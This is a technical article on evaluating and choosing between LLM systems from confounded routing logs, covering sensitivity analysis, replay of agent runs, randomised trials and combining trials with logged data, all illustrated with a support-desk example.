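### Requests with no match

Suppose a fixed rule at the support desk sends every message over 2,000 words to system 0. These messages have no match from system 1, so the matched-pair test leaves them out. Raising Γ doesn't help, because Γ reweights outcomes in the log, and the log has none for system 1 on these messages. If the rule instead used an unrecorded signal, such as the customer's contract, there would be matches, but some requests could only have gone to one system, so the true Γ would be infinite.

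With the long messages excluded, the test is valid only for the remaining traffic. If staff wrote the rule because they expected system 1 to do badly on long messages, extending the result to those messages would probably make system 1 look better than it is.

Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, split a policy's value into a part that can be estimated from the log and a part that cannot, and bound the second part. The simplest bounds use only the range of the outcome. Suppose long messages make up a tenth of traffic and system 0 succeeds on 60% of them. System 1's success rate on them could be anything from 0% to 100%, so moving them to system 1 would change the overall success rate by between −6 and +4 points. If the desk's earlier figures describe the other nine tenths, the lead of r₃ (everything to system 1) over r₀ (nothing to system 1) fails at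 Γ = 1.08 instead of 1.83, ignoring sampling error.

Tighter bounds require an assumption, and Khan and colleagues assume that the average outcome changes by at most L per unit of distance in the recorded features. For a request x without data, the lower bound is then the highest value of μ(x′) − L·d(x, x′) over all requests x′ with data, where μ(x′) is the average outcome at x′ and d(x, x′) is the distance between the two requests. Suppose system 1 succeeds on 65% of messages just under the limit, and its success rate changes by at most 5 points per thousand words. If the long messages average 3,000 words, its rate on them is between 60% and 70%, and moving them to system 1 would change the overall rate by between 0 and +1 point.

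L cannot be estimated from the log, so Khan and colleagues suggest varying it, much as one varies Γ. Their method also assumes that the routing used only recorded features. With hidden confounding, the 65% would also need bounds.

### More than two systems

The matched-pair argument extends to any two systems a and b in a larger pool. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, generalise Rosenbaum's condition to many actions. Write p_a(x, u) for the probability that a request went to system a. For any two systems and any hidden factors u and u′, the condition is

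[p_a(x, u) / p_b(x, u)] / [p_a(x, u′) / p_b(x, u′)] ≤ Γ.

An analyst can therefore keep only the requests that went to a or b, match them and run the usual test. Hidden factors that drew requests to a third system don't bias the comparison if they drew them from a and b in equal proportion. But the result describes only the requests that went to a or b. In this invented example, difficulty is unrecorded and half of all requests are hard:

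| Requests | To system 0 | To system 1 | To system 2 | System 1's true lead over system 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 10% | 10% | 80% | +10 points |
| Easy | 40% | 40% | 20% | −5 points |

Over all traffic, system 1 is 2.5 points better than system 0. But 80% of the requests that went to either of them are easy, so system 1 scores 2 points lower in the matched pairs. No hidden factor influenced the choice between these two systems, so an analyst who considered only that choice would set Γ = 1 and, with enough data, rank the wrong system first. To rank the systems over all traffic, the analyst needs a Γ that holds for every pair of systems. Here that is Γ = 16, because the odds of going to system 2 rather than system 0 were 8 to 1 for hard requests and 1 to 2 for easy ones.

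The marginal sensitivity model has a version for many systems. Basit, Latif and Wahed (2023), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Inverse Probability Weighting Estimators of Causal Effects*, let r_a(x) be the probability that a request with features x went to system a, and r_a(x, y) the same probability given that its outcome under a would be y. For every system a, they require

1/Λ ≤ [r_a(x, y) / (1 − r_a(x, y))] / [r_a(x) / (1 − r_a(x))] ≤ Λ.

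Each system is compared with all the others together, and one Λ covers them all. In the example, Λ = 4 is enough. With J systems, the analyst solves at most J optimisation problems, one for each system's average outcome, and combines the answers to make any comparison. But combining separate worst cases can make the bounds on a difference too wide, as it does with two policies.

Sometimes the choice is a quantity, such as how long a model may reason before it answers. *Towards Robust Matched Observational Studies with General Treatment Types* (2024) extends the matched-pair model to such cases. Each pair has its own limit on hidden bias, and the average of these limits replaces Γ.

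### Matching on text

Two customers rarely write the same message, so an analyst has to match on embeddings or topic labels. Γ then has to cover both hidden bias and the bias from inexact matches, which *Reconciling Overt Bias and Hidden Bias in Sensitivity Analysis* calls overt bias. Anything in the text that influenced the routing but is lost in the embedding acts as a hidden confounder, even though the operator has the full message on file.

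Better text features can reduce the bias without reducing Γ. In the hard-and-easy log from the first section, suppose a classifier labels difficulty correctly 80% of the time, and the analyst matches on its label. The bias against system 1 falls from 13.3 points to 8.9, so the better system now leads by 1.1 points. Γ is still 4, because each label covers both hard and easy requests, but the share of pairs that match a hard request with an easy one falls from 56% to 37%. Limits on average bias reflect this improvement, while a limit on the most biased pair does not.

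The analyst should match only on text written before the assignment. Later messages depend on the system's answers, so matching on them can remove part of the difference between the systems or introduce new bias.

### Learning a router from logged text

*Causal LLM Routing*, the 2025 work by Tsiourvas and colleagues, depends heavily on its text features. Its measure of success is answer quality minus a weight times cost. The method has four steps:

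1. Convert each prompt x into an embedding of 768 or 2,048 numbers, depending on the language model used.
2. From the log, estimate the outcome r̂_t(x) for each system t and the probability p̂(t | x) that the prompt went to it.
3. Combine them into a doubly robust estimate, r̂_t(x) + 1(A = t) · (Y − r̂_t(x)) / p̂(t | x). The second term corrects the outcome model wherever the log has a result, and the estimate is reliable in large samples if either model is right.
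4. Train a neural network to choose systems so that the estimated regret is as small as possible. During training, the network spreads its choice over the systems, because a hard choice would give the training algorithm no gradient to follow.

Because the method assumes ignorability, the embedding must capture everything that affected both the old routing and the outcome.

The experiments used simulated logs, made from two public benchmarks in which every model had answered every prompt. For each prompt, the simulation kept one model's answer, with probability proportional to e raised to that model's accuracy on that prompt. These are results for one benchmark, SPROUT, which has 44,241 prompts and 13 models, averaged over ten trials:

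| Method | Cost weight 0 | Cost weight 500 | Cost weight 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on every model's answers | 86.0 | 67.0 | 58.8 |
| Trained on logs, ignoring selection | 66.9 | 54.1 | 39.0 |
| A separate outcome model for each system | 83.3 | 63.2 | 54.3 |
| Regret minimisation | 85.0 | 65.5 | 57.0 |

Regret minimisation performed nearly as well as the router trained on complete data, but most of the gain over the naive router came from the simpler step of fitting an outcome model for each system.

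The simulated logs probably violated the ignorability assumption, because a model's accuracy on each prompt influenced the assignment and an embedding is unlikely to predict that accuracy exactly. With two models, accuracies of 0 or 1, and an uninformative embedding, Γ would be e² ≈ 7.4.

The method may have done well anyway because this confounding raised every model's apparent success rate. If the 13 models' successes were independent, each model's odds of success in the log would be about 2.5 times its true odds. A true rate of 50% would appear as 71%, and 80% would appear as 91%, so the ranking would stay the same. Sending hard prompts to one model would distort the ranking more, and the experiments did not test that.

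### Users with many requests

Fogarty's test allows several requests from one user because it requires only that the assignments be independent. Its result then applies to the users in the log, but not necessarily to new ones. If users pick one system and stay with it, however, the test counts a single choice many times, which makes its standard error too small.

The analyst can fix this by making the user the unit of analysis. The analyst matches similar users, takes the difference between their success rates as D, and uses Γ to limit the odds that one user rather than the other had system 1. Hansen, Rosenbaum and Small (2014), in *Clustered Treatment Assignments and Sensitivity to Unmeasured Biases in Observational Studies*, apply Rosenbaum's model to whole groups in this way. They found that group assignment increases sampling error but tends to make conclusions less sensitive to hidden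 bias. One of their examples, the 1998 flooding in Bangladesh, has 27 pairs of villages and 291 children. A flood affects a whole village, so the sickliest children in a village are no more likely to be exposed than the others.

Suppose the desk's 1,000 code pairs came from 50 pairs of users with 20 requests each, and one user in each pair had system 1 throughout. Suppose also that the 20 differences within a pair of users have a correlation of 0.1 with each other. If the users' average differences are roughly normally distributed, the two analyses compare as follows:

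| Unit | System 1's lead at Γ = 1, in standard errors | Tipping value | Limit in large samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | 11.0 | 3.2 | 4 |
| User | 6.5 | 5.5 | 10 |

The request-level analysis overstates the evidence at Γ = 1 but understates how much steering of users the ranking can withstand. The two tipping values are not directly comparable, because a Γ for users has to cover factors such as expertise, which may influence the choice of a default system more than difficulty influences the choice for a single request.

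Strezhnev (2026), in *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment*, found the same understatement in regression studies. One study related people's views on climate policy to their county's exposure to rising seas. Its published robustness value was 7.4%, meaning that a confounder would have to explain 7.4% of the remaining variation in both exposure and opinion to remove the estimated effect. A county-level confounder cannot explain differences between people in the same county, and only about a third of the remaining variation in opinion was between counties. Correcting for this raised the value to 12.7%.

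If users have a default system but switch away from it for particular requests, hidden factors act at both the user level and the request level. User expertise is an example of the first, and request difficulty of the second. *Sensitivity Analysis for Clustered Observational Studies* (2025) separates bias due to an omitted group-level factor from bias due to an omitted individual-level one, so an analyst can consider expertise and difficulty separately.

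A user-level comparison also estimates a slightly different effect. Hansen and colleagues allow members of a group to affect one another, so their comparison estimates the effect of treating the whole group. For the desk, this is the effect of giving a user system 1 for every request, including any benefit from getting used to it. A router that switches systems from request to request might not produce that benefit.

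### Ratings that users choose to give

The logs contain a rating only when the user chose to leave one. Γ bounds hidden bias in which system each user got, but not in who rated the answer, so missing ratings can reverse a ranking even when every assignment was random.

Suppose two systems each satisfy 70% of users. With system 0, a tenth of users leave a rating, whether or not they are satisfied. With system 1, a tenth of satisfied users leave one, but only a twentieth of dissatisfied users do, perhaps because the rest close the window. Among users who leave ratings, 82% are satisfied with system 1 and 70% with system 0. The odds ratio is 2, so in a large log the false ranking would have a tipping value of 2 even with no hidden confounding.

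To correct for this, let q be the probability that a satisfied user leaves a rating divided by the probability that a dissatisfied one does. Each system has its own q, which multiplies its odds of satisfaction among the ratings. For a single group of requests, the ranking therefore fails at

Γ = (odds ratio among the ratings) · q₀ / q₁.

In the example, this is 2 · 1/2 = 1, so the ratings don't support any ranking. If dissatisfied users are equally reluctant to rate either system, q cancels and the usual tipping value still applies.

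The operator cannot estimate q from the log, but could estimate it by surveying a random sample of users who left no rating. Using an outcome that exists for every request, such as whether the tests passed or the customer wrote again within a week, is simpler still. Bounds that allow the missing ratings to take any value are useless here because they would put satisfaction with system 1 between 7% and 98.5%. Frauen and colleagues list selectively observed outcomes among the obstacles to learning from language-model logs, and propose sensitivity analysis and explicit models of the missing data as research directions.

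### Versions under one name

Updating a system without changing its name in the log breaks the consistency condition, which Zheng, D'Amour and Franks (2022) call "no hidden versions of the treatments" in *Copula-based Sensitivity Analysis for Multi-Treatment Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding*. Suppose system 1 succeeded on 60% of requests before an update and 80% after it, with half of its logged requests from each period. Its average is 70%, so if system 0 succeeded on 75% throughout, system 0 ranks first in the log, although the current system 1 is 5 points better. An update that made system 1 worse could cause the opposite error.

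No value of Γ accounts for changes in a system's version, because Γ limits only how far assignment departs from random, and the assignments may have been entirely random. The operator should log a version identifier, match requests only within periods when neither system changed, and treat each version as a separate system. Results for an old version are then evidence about the new one only if the operator assumes that the two are similar. If the provider doesn't disclose its updates, running a fixed set of test requests every day can reveal some of them.

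### Agents that take many steps

An agent on a long task may call a model dozens of times, and a router or a person may choose the model each time. If hidden factors influence every choice, their effects compound.

Namkoong and colleagues show this with a deliberately simple example. Half of all tasks are going to succeed and half are going to fail, whatever anyone does. A hidden factor reveals which, and at each step it shifts the choice between two actions. For tasks that will succeed, the odds of action 1 are √Γ, and for the others they are 1/√Γ, so Rosenbaum's condition holds at every step. Among runs that chose action 1 throughout T steps, successes outnumber failures by Γ^(T/2) to 1. With Γ = 1.5 and unlimited data, an analyst who ignores confounding gets these estimates:

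| Steps | Success rate of "always action 1" | Success rate of "always action 0" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| 5 | 73.4% | 26.6% |
| 10 | 88.4% | 11.6% |
| 20 | 98.3% | 1.7% |

Both true rates are 50%. The odds ratio between the two policies is Γ^T, so even a Γ of 1.1 per step produces an odds ratio of 117 over 50 steps. If the analyst thinks confounding this strong may have acted at every step, valid bounds from any method must allow for the whole difference being bias.

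The prospects are better if hidden factors influenced only one known step. In Namkoong and colleagues' sepsis example, unrecorded illnesses may affect a doctor's first decision about antibiotics, but staff then follow a standard protocol based on recorded measurements. Their method adjusts the other steps by inverse-probability weighting and uses Yadlowsky and colleagues' worst case at the confounded step. It averages over what the policy would do later, so it needs only one fitted model for each action available at the confounded step, rather than one for every possible sequence of later actions.

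One test of these bounds used a sepsis simulator with up to five steps and eight combinations of treatments, where the true Γ at the first step was 5. The bounds ranked immediate antibiotics above no initial antibiotics up to Γ = 5.6. A naive bound, which divides every good outcome by Γ and multiplies every bad one by it, failed at 1.75. In a two-step simulation of speech therapy for autistic children, with no confounding in the data, the corresponding values were 2.78 and 1.32. In both simulations the experimenters knew which step, if any, was confounded, but an operator would have to work that out from what they know about the routing.

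An agent log fits this model if a person chose the first model and a router with recorded inputs made every later choice. If one system handles each task throughout, the task counts as one decision, and the ordinary methods for comparing two systems apply. Copilot's Auto setting comes close to this in short conversations.

With two to five confounded steps, the optimisation is no longer convex, and Namkoong and colleagues did not solve that case. *Sharp Bounds for Generalized Causal Sensitivity Analysis* (2023) extends the marginal sensitivity model to treatments that vary over time, which may help with short sequences.

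Estimation also gets harder as tasks get longer, because fewer logged runs resemble the policy under evaluation. In the simulations, it became difficult beyond about ten steps. If each step were assigned to one of two systems with equal probability, only one ten-step run in 1,024 would be expected to use system 1 throughout.

### Switching models in the middle of a task

Many evaluations of agent routers avoid these calculations by replaying logged runs. They substitute another model's recorded output where the router would have switched and assume the rest of the run would have been the same. But an agent's command changes the files and messages it sees next, so a different command can lead to a different run. *The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measures how much the runs differ.

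The experiment used software-repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified and two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 14 billion parameters. One model first ran a task to the end, with a limit of 50 steps. The agent's working environment and message history were then restored to their state 30% or 70% of the way through, and the other model continued from there. In a control run, the original model continued from the same point, which showed how much a run changes without a switch. Six sets of 30 tasks gave about 900 runs.

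The table gives the edit distance between the commands in the original run and those in the continued run, from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). It also gives the share of the original run's remaining steps that came before the first difference. Replay would evaluate only those steps in the right state.

| Switch | Point | Edit distance, switch | Edit distance, control | Valid steps, switch | Valid steps, control |
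|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small to large | 30% | 0.94 | 0.67 | 3% | 27% |
| Small to large | 70% | 0.75 | 0.49 | 34% | 63% |
| Large to small | 30% | 0.90 | 0.23 | 8% | 74% |
| Large to small | 70% | 0.61 | 0.16 | 39% | 86% |

About three quarters of the early switches produced a different command at the first step. The small model's controls also varied a lot, even though its settings were meant to make its output repeatable, so some of the divergence was not caused by switching. Switches late in a task changed less, partly because the new model started from the work already done.

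Switching models changed the outcome of five runs, across three tasks. Three switches to the larger model turned a failure into a success, and two switches to the smaller model turned a success into a failure. The outcome did not change in any of the 359 control runs. Gonuguntla then tested a replay method that uses the new model's own complete run on the same task to predict the result of a switch. Its predictions matched the real results at least 97% of the time, but only because nearly every run failed. It missed all three successes that came from switching and predicted two successes that did not happen. Predicting failure every time would have been right on two of those five runs.

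The study's evidence that runs diverge is strong, but its evidence about results is weak because the two models solved at most 3% of tasks in their original runs. The study also did not test whether replay ranks whole routers incorrectly. Current models solve far more of these tasks and might behave differently after a switch.

Gonuguntla gives two reasons why standard reweighting does not easily fix replay. The weights multiply over as many as 50 steps, so a few runs dominate the estimate, and a logged model assigns almost no probability to the exact text that another model would write. Operators who are only choosing between models can avoid the second problem if they weight runs by the probability of choosing each model instead of the probability of each command. This requires logs in which some runs switched models, because Γ cannot make up for missing data on switching.

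### Overrides based on unrecorded knowledge

Hidden factors can also make the logging policy better than every policy that might replace it. Suppose half of the desk's requests concern an old product and half a new one, and the log doesn't record which. System 1 succeeds on 90% of requests about the new product and 50% of those about the old one, and system 0 has the opposite rates. Staff know which product a customer has and pick the better system 80% of the time.

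The logging policy then succeeds on 82% of requests. Any policy that uses only recorded features succeeds on 70%, because those features don't distinguish the two products. An analyst who assumes no hidden confounding will see an 82% success rate for each system and expect the same rate from sending every request to either one. If the desk automates the choice on that basis, its success rate will fall by 12 percentage points.

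An operator should therefore include the logging policy among the candidates, because a ranking of the new policies alone would not reveal the loss.

The staff's choice can also be an input to the policy. *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes* (2026) describes work by Stensrud and colleagues (2024) on rules that use a person's natural treatment value, meaning the treatment that person would take if no rule assigned one. Such rules have been called superoptimal because they can beat the best rule based on recorded features alone. At the desk, one such policy would keep the staff's choice when they pick system 1 and override it when they pick system 0. The earlier bounds for comparing a policy with the logging policy apply directly to this one. Its true gain on the overridden requests is −24 points, so the desk should keep the staff's choices there too.

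A policy of this kind needs staff to keep making informed choices. *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes* points out that people have little reason to state a preference, or even to think about one, once an algorithm makes the decision. For sequences of decisions, it proposes following the person's choices until the best time to depart from them, then letting an algorithm decide using the recorded features and the person's earlier choices. For an agent task, a developer could choose the model for the first few steps, and the router would then take over with those choices as part of its input.

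## What randomised routing and replayed outputs add

An operator who controls the router can assign a small share of requests at random, instead of leaving every assignment to users, staff and unrecorded signals. If the router records the probabilities it used, the operator can compare systems on that share without choosing a value of Γ.

### Assigning a share of traffic at random

*Increasing Power for Observational Studies of Aberrant Response* (2019) reviews a framework in which Γ limits how far assignment among matched subjects can depart from random. Random routing rules out such departures. Two requests with the same recorded features and routing probability had equal odds of going to system 1, whatever their hidden factors, so Γ is exactly 1.

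A workable procedure has three steps:

1. Before anyone can intervene, the router decides at random whether a request joins the trial.
2. If it does, the router draws a system with a known probability and stores the draw, the probability and the system's version.
3. If the user later switches systems, the analyst still counts the request under the system that the router drew.

The third step matters because people who switch differ from people who don't, so dropping or moving their requests would bring the confounding back. The trial then measures the effect of offering a request to a system first, which is also what a router does.

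The operator can randomise single requests or whole customers. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) describes tests that randomised whole customers. Both groups of customers went through the same seasons and marketing campaigns, and the same pool of staff handled their escalations. The experimenters also compared the groups' traffic and escalation rates from before the test, which is a simple way to catch a faulty randomiser.

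*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) reports a randomised test designed to run for eight days and send 45% of eligible traffic to a new support agent and 45% to the scripted bot it might replace. The agent automated 80.8% of 17,745 conversations and the bot 63.3% of 17,552. If the same difference came from a log of ordinary use, it would hold only up to Γ = 2.4. Average customer satisfaction was slightly lower with the agent (4.38) than with the bot (4.45). If only some customers gave a score, missing ratings could explain that difference despite the randomisation.

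### What a trial costs

For a one-sided 5% test with an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of δ, each system needs about

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / δ²

randomised requests, where p₁ and p₀ are the success rates. The last column of the table gives the Γ at which the same ranking fails in an unlimited log with these rates.

| Success rates | Lead | Randomised requests per system | Γ at which a log fails |
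|---|---|---|---|
| 66% and 64% | 2 points | 7,000 | 1.09 |
| 67.5% and 62.5% | 5 points | 1,100 | 1.25 |
| 70% and 60% | 10 points | 280 | 1.56 |

If hidden factors could have changed the odds of assignment by 10%, no log, however large, is enough to settle the two-point case. Weighting has this kind of limit, as matched pairs do. *Design Sensitivity and Its Implications for Weighted Observational Studies* (2023) derives design sensitivities for weighted estimators, including under the marginal sensitivity model.

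Randomising also loses some successes, because half of the trial's requests go to the worse system. If the success rates differ by two percentage points, sending 7,000 requests to the worse system loses about 140 successes. If they differ by ten points, the worse system gets only 280 requests and the loss is 28. The total loss is smaller with the larger difference because the trial can stop much sooner.

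Two-point differences occur in practice. According to VentureBeat, when the customer-service company Intercom launched its own model, Fin Apex 1.0, it reported a resolution rate of 73.1%, compared with 71.1% for both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. A trial would need about 6,200 conversations per model to detect a gap of that size. For two models, that is about 0.6% of the more than two million conversations Intercom's support agent handles each week. A support desk with a few hundred requests a day would need more than a month, even if it randomised every request.

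Randomising by customer requires more requests. If each customer sends 20 requests whose outcomes have a correlation of 0.1, the two-point case needs 2.9 times as many, or about 1,000 customers per system. As with user-level matching, the result applies to customers who always get the same system.

If the incumbent, system 0, would otherwise handle every request, an operator can run the trial with fewer requests to the challenger, system 1. Giving each request a 5% chance of going to system 1 makes all the traffic part of the trial, so the operator knows system 0's success rate almost exactly. The two-point case then needs only about 3,700 requests on system 1.

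### Combining a trial with the log

When an operator can't randomise enough requests, the log may still make the trial's estimate more precise. The simplest combination is a weighted average,

(1 − λ) · (trial estimate) + λ · (log estimate).

If the trial's standard error is σ and the log is so large that its only error is a bias b, an estimate with weight λ on the log and 1 − λ on the trial has mean squared error (1 − λ)²σ² + λ²b². This is smallest at λ = σ²/(σ² + b²). With 280 randomised requests per system, σ is about 4 points. If the log's bias is 1 point, the best weight on the log is 0.94, and the typical error falls from 4 points to 1. In the hard-and-easy log from the first section, the bias is 13.3 points, so the best weight is 0.08 and the typical error falls only to 3.8 points.

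The operator doesn't know b, so Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Validated Causal Inference*, choose λ by cross-validation. They split the trial into several parts. For each λ, they combine the log with all but one part, compare the result with the estimate from the part they left out, and repeat this for every part. They then pick the λ with the smallest average squared difference. When there are recorded features, λ sets the relative weight of the log and the trial in fitting a model.

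Yang and colleagues' main example is a 1970s job-training experiment with 185 trainees and 260 controls, in which training raised average earnings by about $1,800. When they replaced the controls with 2,490 people from a national survey, who earned far more to begin with, training seemed to lower earnings by $15,200. Cross-validation gave the survey a weight close to zero before adjustment for recorded characteristics and an average weight of 0.77 afterwards. The method can therefore detect a useless log, at least when the bias is this large.

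The method is less reliable when the trial is tiny. In simulations with 50 trial subjects and an extreme bias, cross-validation occasionally gave the biased data a small positive weight, which caused a large error. Yang and colleagues consider biases of that size very unlikely in real data. They also prove that the mean squared error shrinks in inverse proportion to the trial's size, however biased the log is. The trial alone gives the same rate, so adding a biased log may not improve the estimate. Unlike the matched-pair test, this result does not limit the chance of ranking the wrong system first, because it concerns only average error.

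The operator can also plan the trial so that its estimates can be combined with those from the logs. *Designing Experiments Toward Shrinkage Estimation* (2022) considers how to allocate trial subjects when the analyst will later shrink the trial's estimates towards observational ones. Under a condition that can hold even when the observational data are confounded, the combined estimates have a lower expected error than the trial's own.

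### Replaying models on stored requests

A trial uses one system per request, but an operator who has stored the requests can run every system on all of them. If the outcome depends only on the request and the output, this replay is enough to rank the systems without randomised traffic or Γ. For example, the operator can run a test suite on each system's patches and compare the pass rates.

Many outcomes also depend on the user. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of outcome from Airbnb's replacement of its support assistant. Engineers first ran the old and new assistants on the same requests, while customers saw only the old one's replies. This showed that the new assistant would refer customers to staff less often, and a small randomised live test reproduced the drop. Only that test could show whether customers solved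 their problems without staff. The share who did was 5.1 percentage points higher with the new assistant, with a 95% interval from −2 to +12. The test would have needed roughly three times as much traffic to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of that size.

Replaying requests supplies the missing outputs, but scoring those outputs with ratings from the log can preserve the confounding. Suppose the hard requests in the hard-and-easy log were hard because the customer was demanding, and nothing in the text showed it. Replaying both systems on all 600 requests gives 1,200 outputs. If the analyst scores them by how customers in the log rated each system's outputs, system 1 still gets 63.3% and system 0 still gets 66.7%, because demanding customers gave most of the ratings for system 1 and a smaller share of those for system 0.

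Jin and Syrgkanis solve this by taking the scores from a small experiment. Their design has three sources. The log is large, but users chose the models in it. The experiment records the same information for fewer requests, with the model drawn at random. The replay can run any model on any stored context, but produces only outputs. They make five assumptions:

1. The experiment draws the model at random, independently of the user's hidden state.
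2. A replayed model produces outputs with the same probabilities as it would in live use, and the experiment covers the kinds of output that the replay produces.
3. Given the context, the output and the user's hidden state, the score follows the same distribution in the log, in the experiment and after deployment.
4. Given the context and the model, the user's hidden state does not affect the output.
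5. The experiment's contexts represent the requests for which the operator wants to know the models' values.

Write s(x, m) for the average score in the experiment among requests with context x and output m. Their theorem is

E[Y(a) | X = x] = E[s(x, M)],

where M is the output from replaying model a on context x. Averaging over contexts gives the model's value, V(a). Using the model that a policy r would pick for each context gives V(r) in the same way. The log does not appear in the formula, so confounding in the log cannot affect the result.

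The proof starts from the first and fourth assumptions. Under them, the choice of model in the experiment carries no information about the user beyond what is in the context, and neither does the output once the context and model are known. The people who rated output m for context x are therefore a representative sample of everyone with that context, and s(x, m) is the average score that whole group would give it. The third assumption makes this score valid after deployment, the second gives the right mix of outputs for each model, and the fifth gives the right mix of contexts.

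The experiment alone identifies the value of each model in it, because the average score of the requests randomly routed to a model is an unbiased estimate of that model's value. Replay makes a small experiment more informative. With 20 models and 20 randomised ratings, each model has about one rating, which is too few to compare averages usefully, but a scoring rule fitted to all 20 ratings can be applied to every model's outputs.

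The assumptions fail in some common situations. The theorem assumes that the choice of system affects the score only through the output, but the same text can get different scores if users see a model's name and rate it by reputation, or if one model is slower. The fourth assumption limits the theorem to single replies, because in a longer conversation the user's hidden state shapes the later messages. When agents take many steps, a replayed run can also diverge from the original.

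In *OTROPE*, Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026) use replayed outputs without an experiment. They have human ratings for an old model's answers but none for the new model's. They score the new answers with an automatic judge and use the human ratings to correct its scores, giving more weight to old answers that are close in meaning to the new ones. They assume that the true score depends only on the prompt and the answer, which suits a panel of trained raters better than customers with different needs.

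### Tests on summaries and code

Jin and Syrgkanis then asked whether the log is still useful once the experiment and replay have identified the values. They compared six ways of fitting the scoring rule. In the first benchmark, 20 summarisation systems each summarised 48 difficult news articles, and a language model rated the summaries for faithfulness, coverage, clarity and conciseness. Four simulated types of user weighted these qualities differently.

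The 48 settings differed in the strength of confounding, the sizes of the log and the experiment, and the scoring formula. Each method recommended a system for each new article. Excess regret is the average percentage by which a method's regret exceeded that of the best method in the same setting.

| Method | Average rank | Excess regret |
|---|---|---|
| Pool log and experiment, with λ chosen by cross-validation | 2.04 | 4.8% |
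| Log only | 2.83 | 7.9% |
| Experiment only | 2.90 | 8.8% |
| Fit to the log, then correct with the experiment | 3.21 | 7.9% |
| The same, with a pooled correction | 4.40 | 24.0% |
| Learn features from the log, then fit to the experiment | 5.62 | 77.6% |

The first method is an adaptation of Yang and colleagues' cross-validation. The next table shows regret in points on a 100-point scale, for the simpler of two scoring formulas:

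| Method | Log of 2,000, 20 randomised ratings | Log of 2,000, 200 ratings | Log of 20,000, 20 ratings | Log of 20,000, 200 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled by cross-validation | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Log only | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| Experiment only | 1.70 | 1.21 | 1.40 | 1.18 |

The methods that used the log did better with 20 randomised ratings, but the experiment-only method was slightly ahead with 200. These differences are small compared with the noise. The experiment-only method ignores the log, so its regret with 20 ratings should not depend on the log's size, yet it was 1.70 in one column and 1.40 in the other.

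The log-only method made no correction for confounding but was often close to the best, probably because the simulated users disagreed only mildly. A summary that is faithful, complete, clear and short pleases all four types, so it matters little which type rated it. The second scoring formula gave high scores almost only to summaries that excelled at what each type valued most. With that formula, average regret was 3.8 points for the experiment alone, 4.2 for the pooled method and 4.8 for the log alone.

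The best method also depended on the operator's goal. Ranking requires an estimate of each system's overall value. The method that learned features from the log estimated this most accurately, although it was the worst at recommending systems. Averaged over experiments with 100, 200 and 800 ratings, its error was 2.0 points, compared with 4.8 for both the log-only and pooled methods and 8.4 for the experiment-only method. None of these errors is small enough to reliably rank systems that differ by 2 points.

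The second benchmark used software issues from SWE-bench Verified, with one stored patch from each coding agent for each issue. The score combined whether the patch fixed the issue, how large and how localised the patch was, and how closely it kept to the issue. Jin and Syrgkanis varied the weight on true fixes from 0 to 1, using a log of 2,000 records and 100 randomised ratings.

Below a weight of about 0.25, the method that learned features from the log was among the best, because its features describe the patch's form. Above that weight, the log-only and pooled methods were better. The feature method's regret was 0.4 points lower than the better of those two at a weight of 0, and 4.2 points higher at a weight of 1. The log's success at high weights is unsurprising, because a patch that works is better for every type of user. In 20 of the 25 combinations tested, the top two methods were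 less than 0.15 points apart, so it usually mattered little which came first.

Both benchmarks used real outputs, judge ratings and test results, but Jin and Syrgkanis created the confounding by simulating user types and the users' choices of model. They drew both the log and the experiment from the same stored pool. The results are therefore weak evidence about how biased real logs are. Jin and Syrgkanis advise confirming deployment decisions with live randomised tests.

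### Choosing what to randomise at the support desk

Bounds from the log can show where randomised traffic is most useful. The table applies the sample-size formula to the support desk's log, using the variance of the differences within its matched pairs. The sample sizes assume that the log's estimated leads are correct.

| Type of request | System 1's lead in the log | Tipping value | Possible lead at Γ = 2 | Randomised requests per system |
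|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 18 points | 3.20 | +9 to +31.5 points | 50 |
| Documents | 10 points | 1.70 | 0 to +22.5 points | 180 |
| Chat | 2 points | 1.04 | −6 to +10.5 points | 3,400 |

If the operator considers Γ above 2 implausible, moving code and documents to system 1 can't make the desk worse off, apart from sampling error. The operator can then adopt r₂ immediately and use its randomised traffic for chat, the only type on which r₂ and r₃ disagree. If Γ could be as high as 3, system 1 might be almost 7 points worse on documents, which the operator could check with only 180 randomised documents per system. Rankings that withstand a lot of confounding usually involve large leads, which a trial can also confirm quickly. The log's advantage is that it already exists, so the operator can use it to rule out poor candidates before any customer has to try them.

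The desk can also use the log to decide how the trial divides its requests between types. Rosenman and Owen (2021), in *Designing Experiments Informed by Observational Studies*, use the marginal sensitivity model to bound each group's success rates, then use those bounds to bound the variance of its outcomes. They choose the allocation that does best against equal allocation in the worst case. In data from a large trial of hormone therapy, this lowered the squared error of the groups' estimated effects by 0 to 6% compared with equal allocation. For the desk, concentrating on chat matters far more than fine-tuning the allocation.

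A chat trial is useful long before it reaches 3,400 requests per system. With about 125 per system, its 95% confidence interval is as narrow as the log's interval at Γ = 2. With 400, the margin of error is 4.6 points, so if the estimated lead were 2 points, the desk could largely rule out the 6-point loss that is consistent with the log. The trial would also give a lower bound on the confounding in the old chat log.

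If the desk randomises 10% of its chat requests, the trial will need about 68,000 chat requests in total to reach full size. The earlier compromise for limiting regret, which sends a random 64% of chat to system 1, also serves as a trial if the router records its random draws, and it would need only about 7,400. If system 1's true lead on chat is half a point, even this trial will probably fail to detect it, but choosing the wrong system would then lower the desk's overall success rate by only a quarter of a point.
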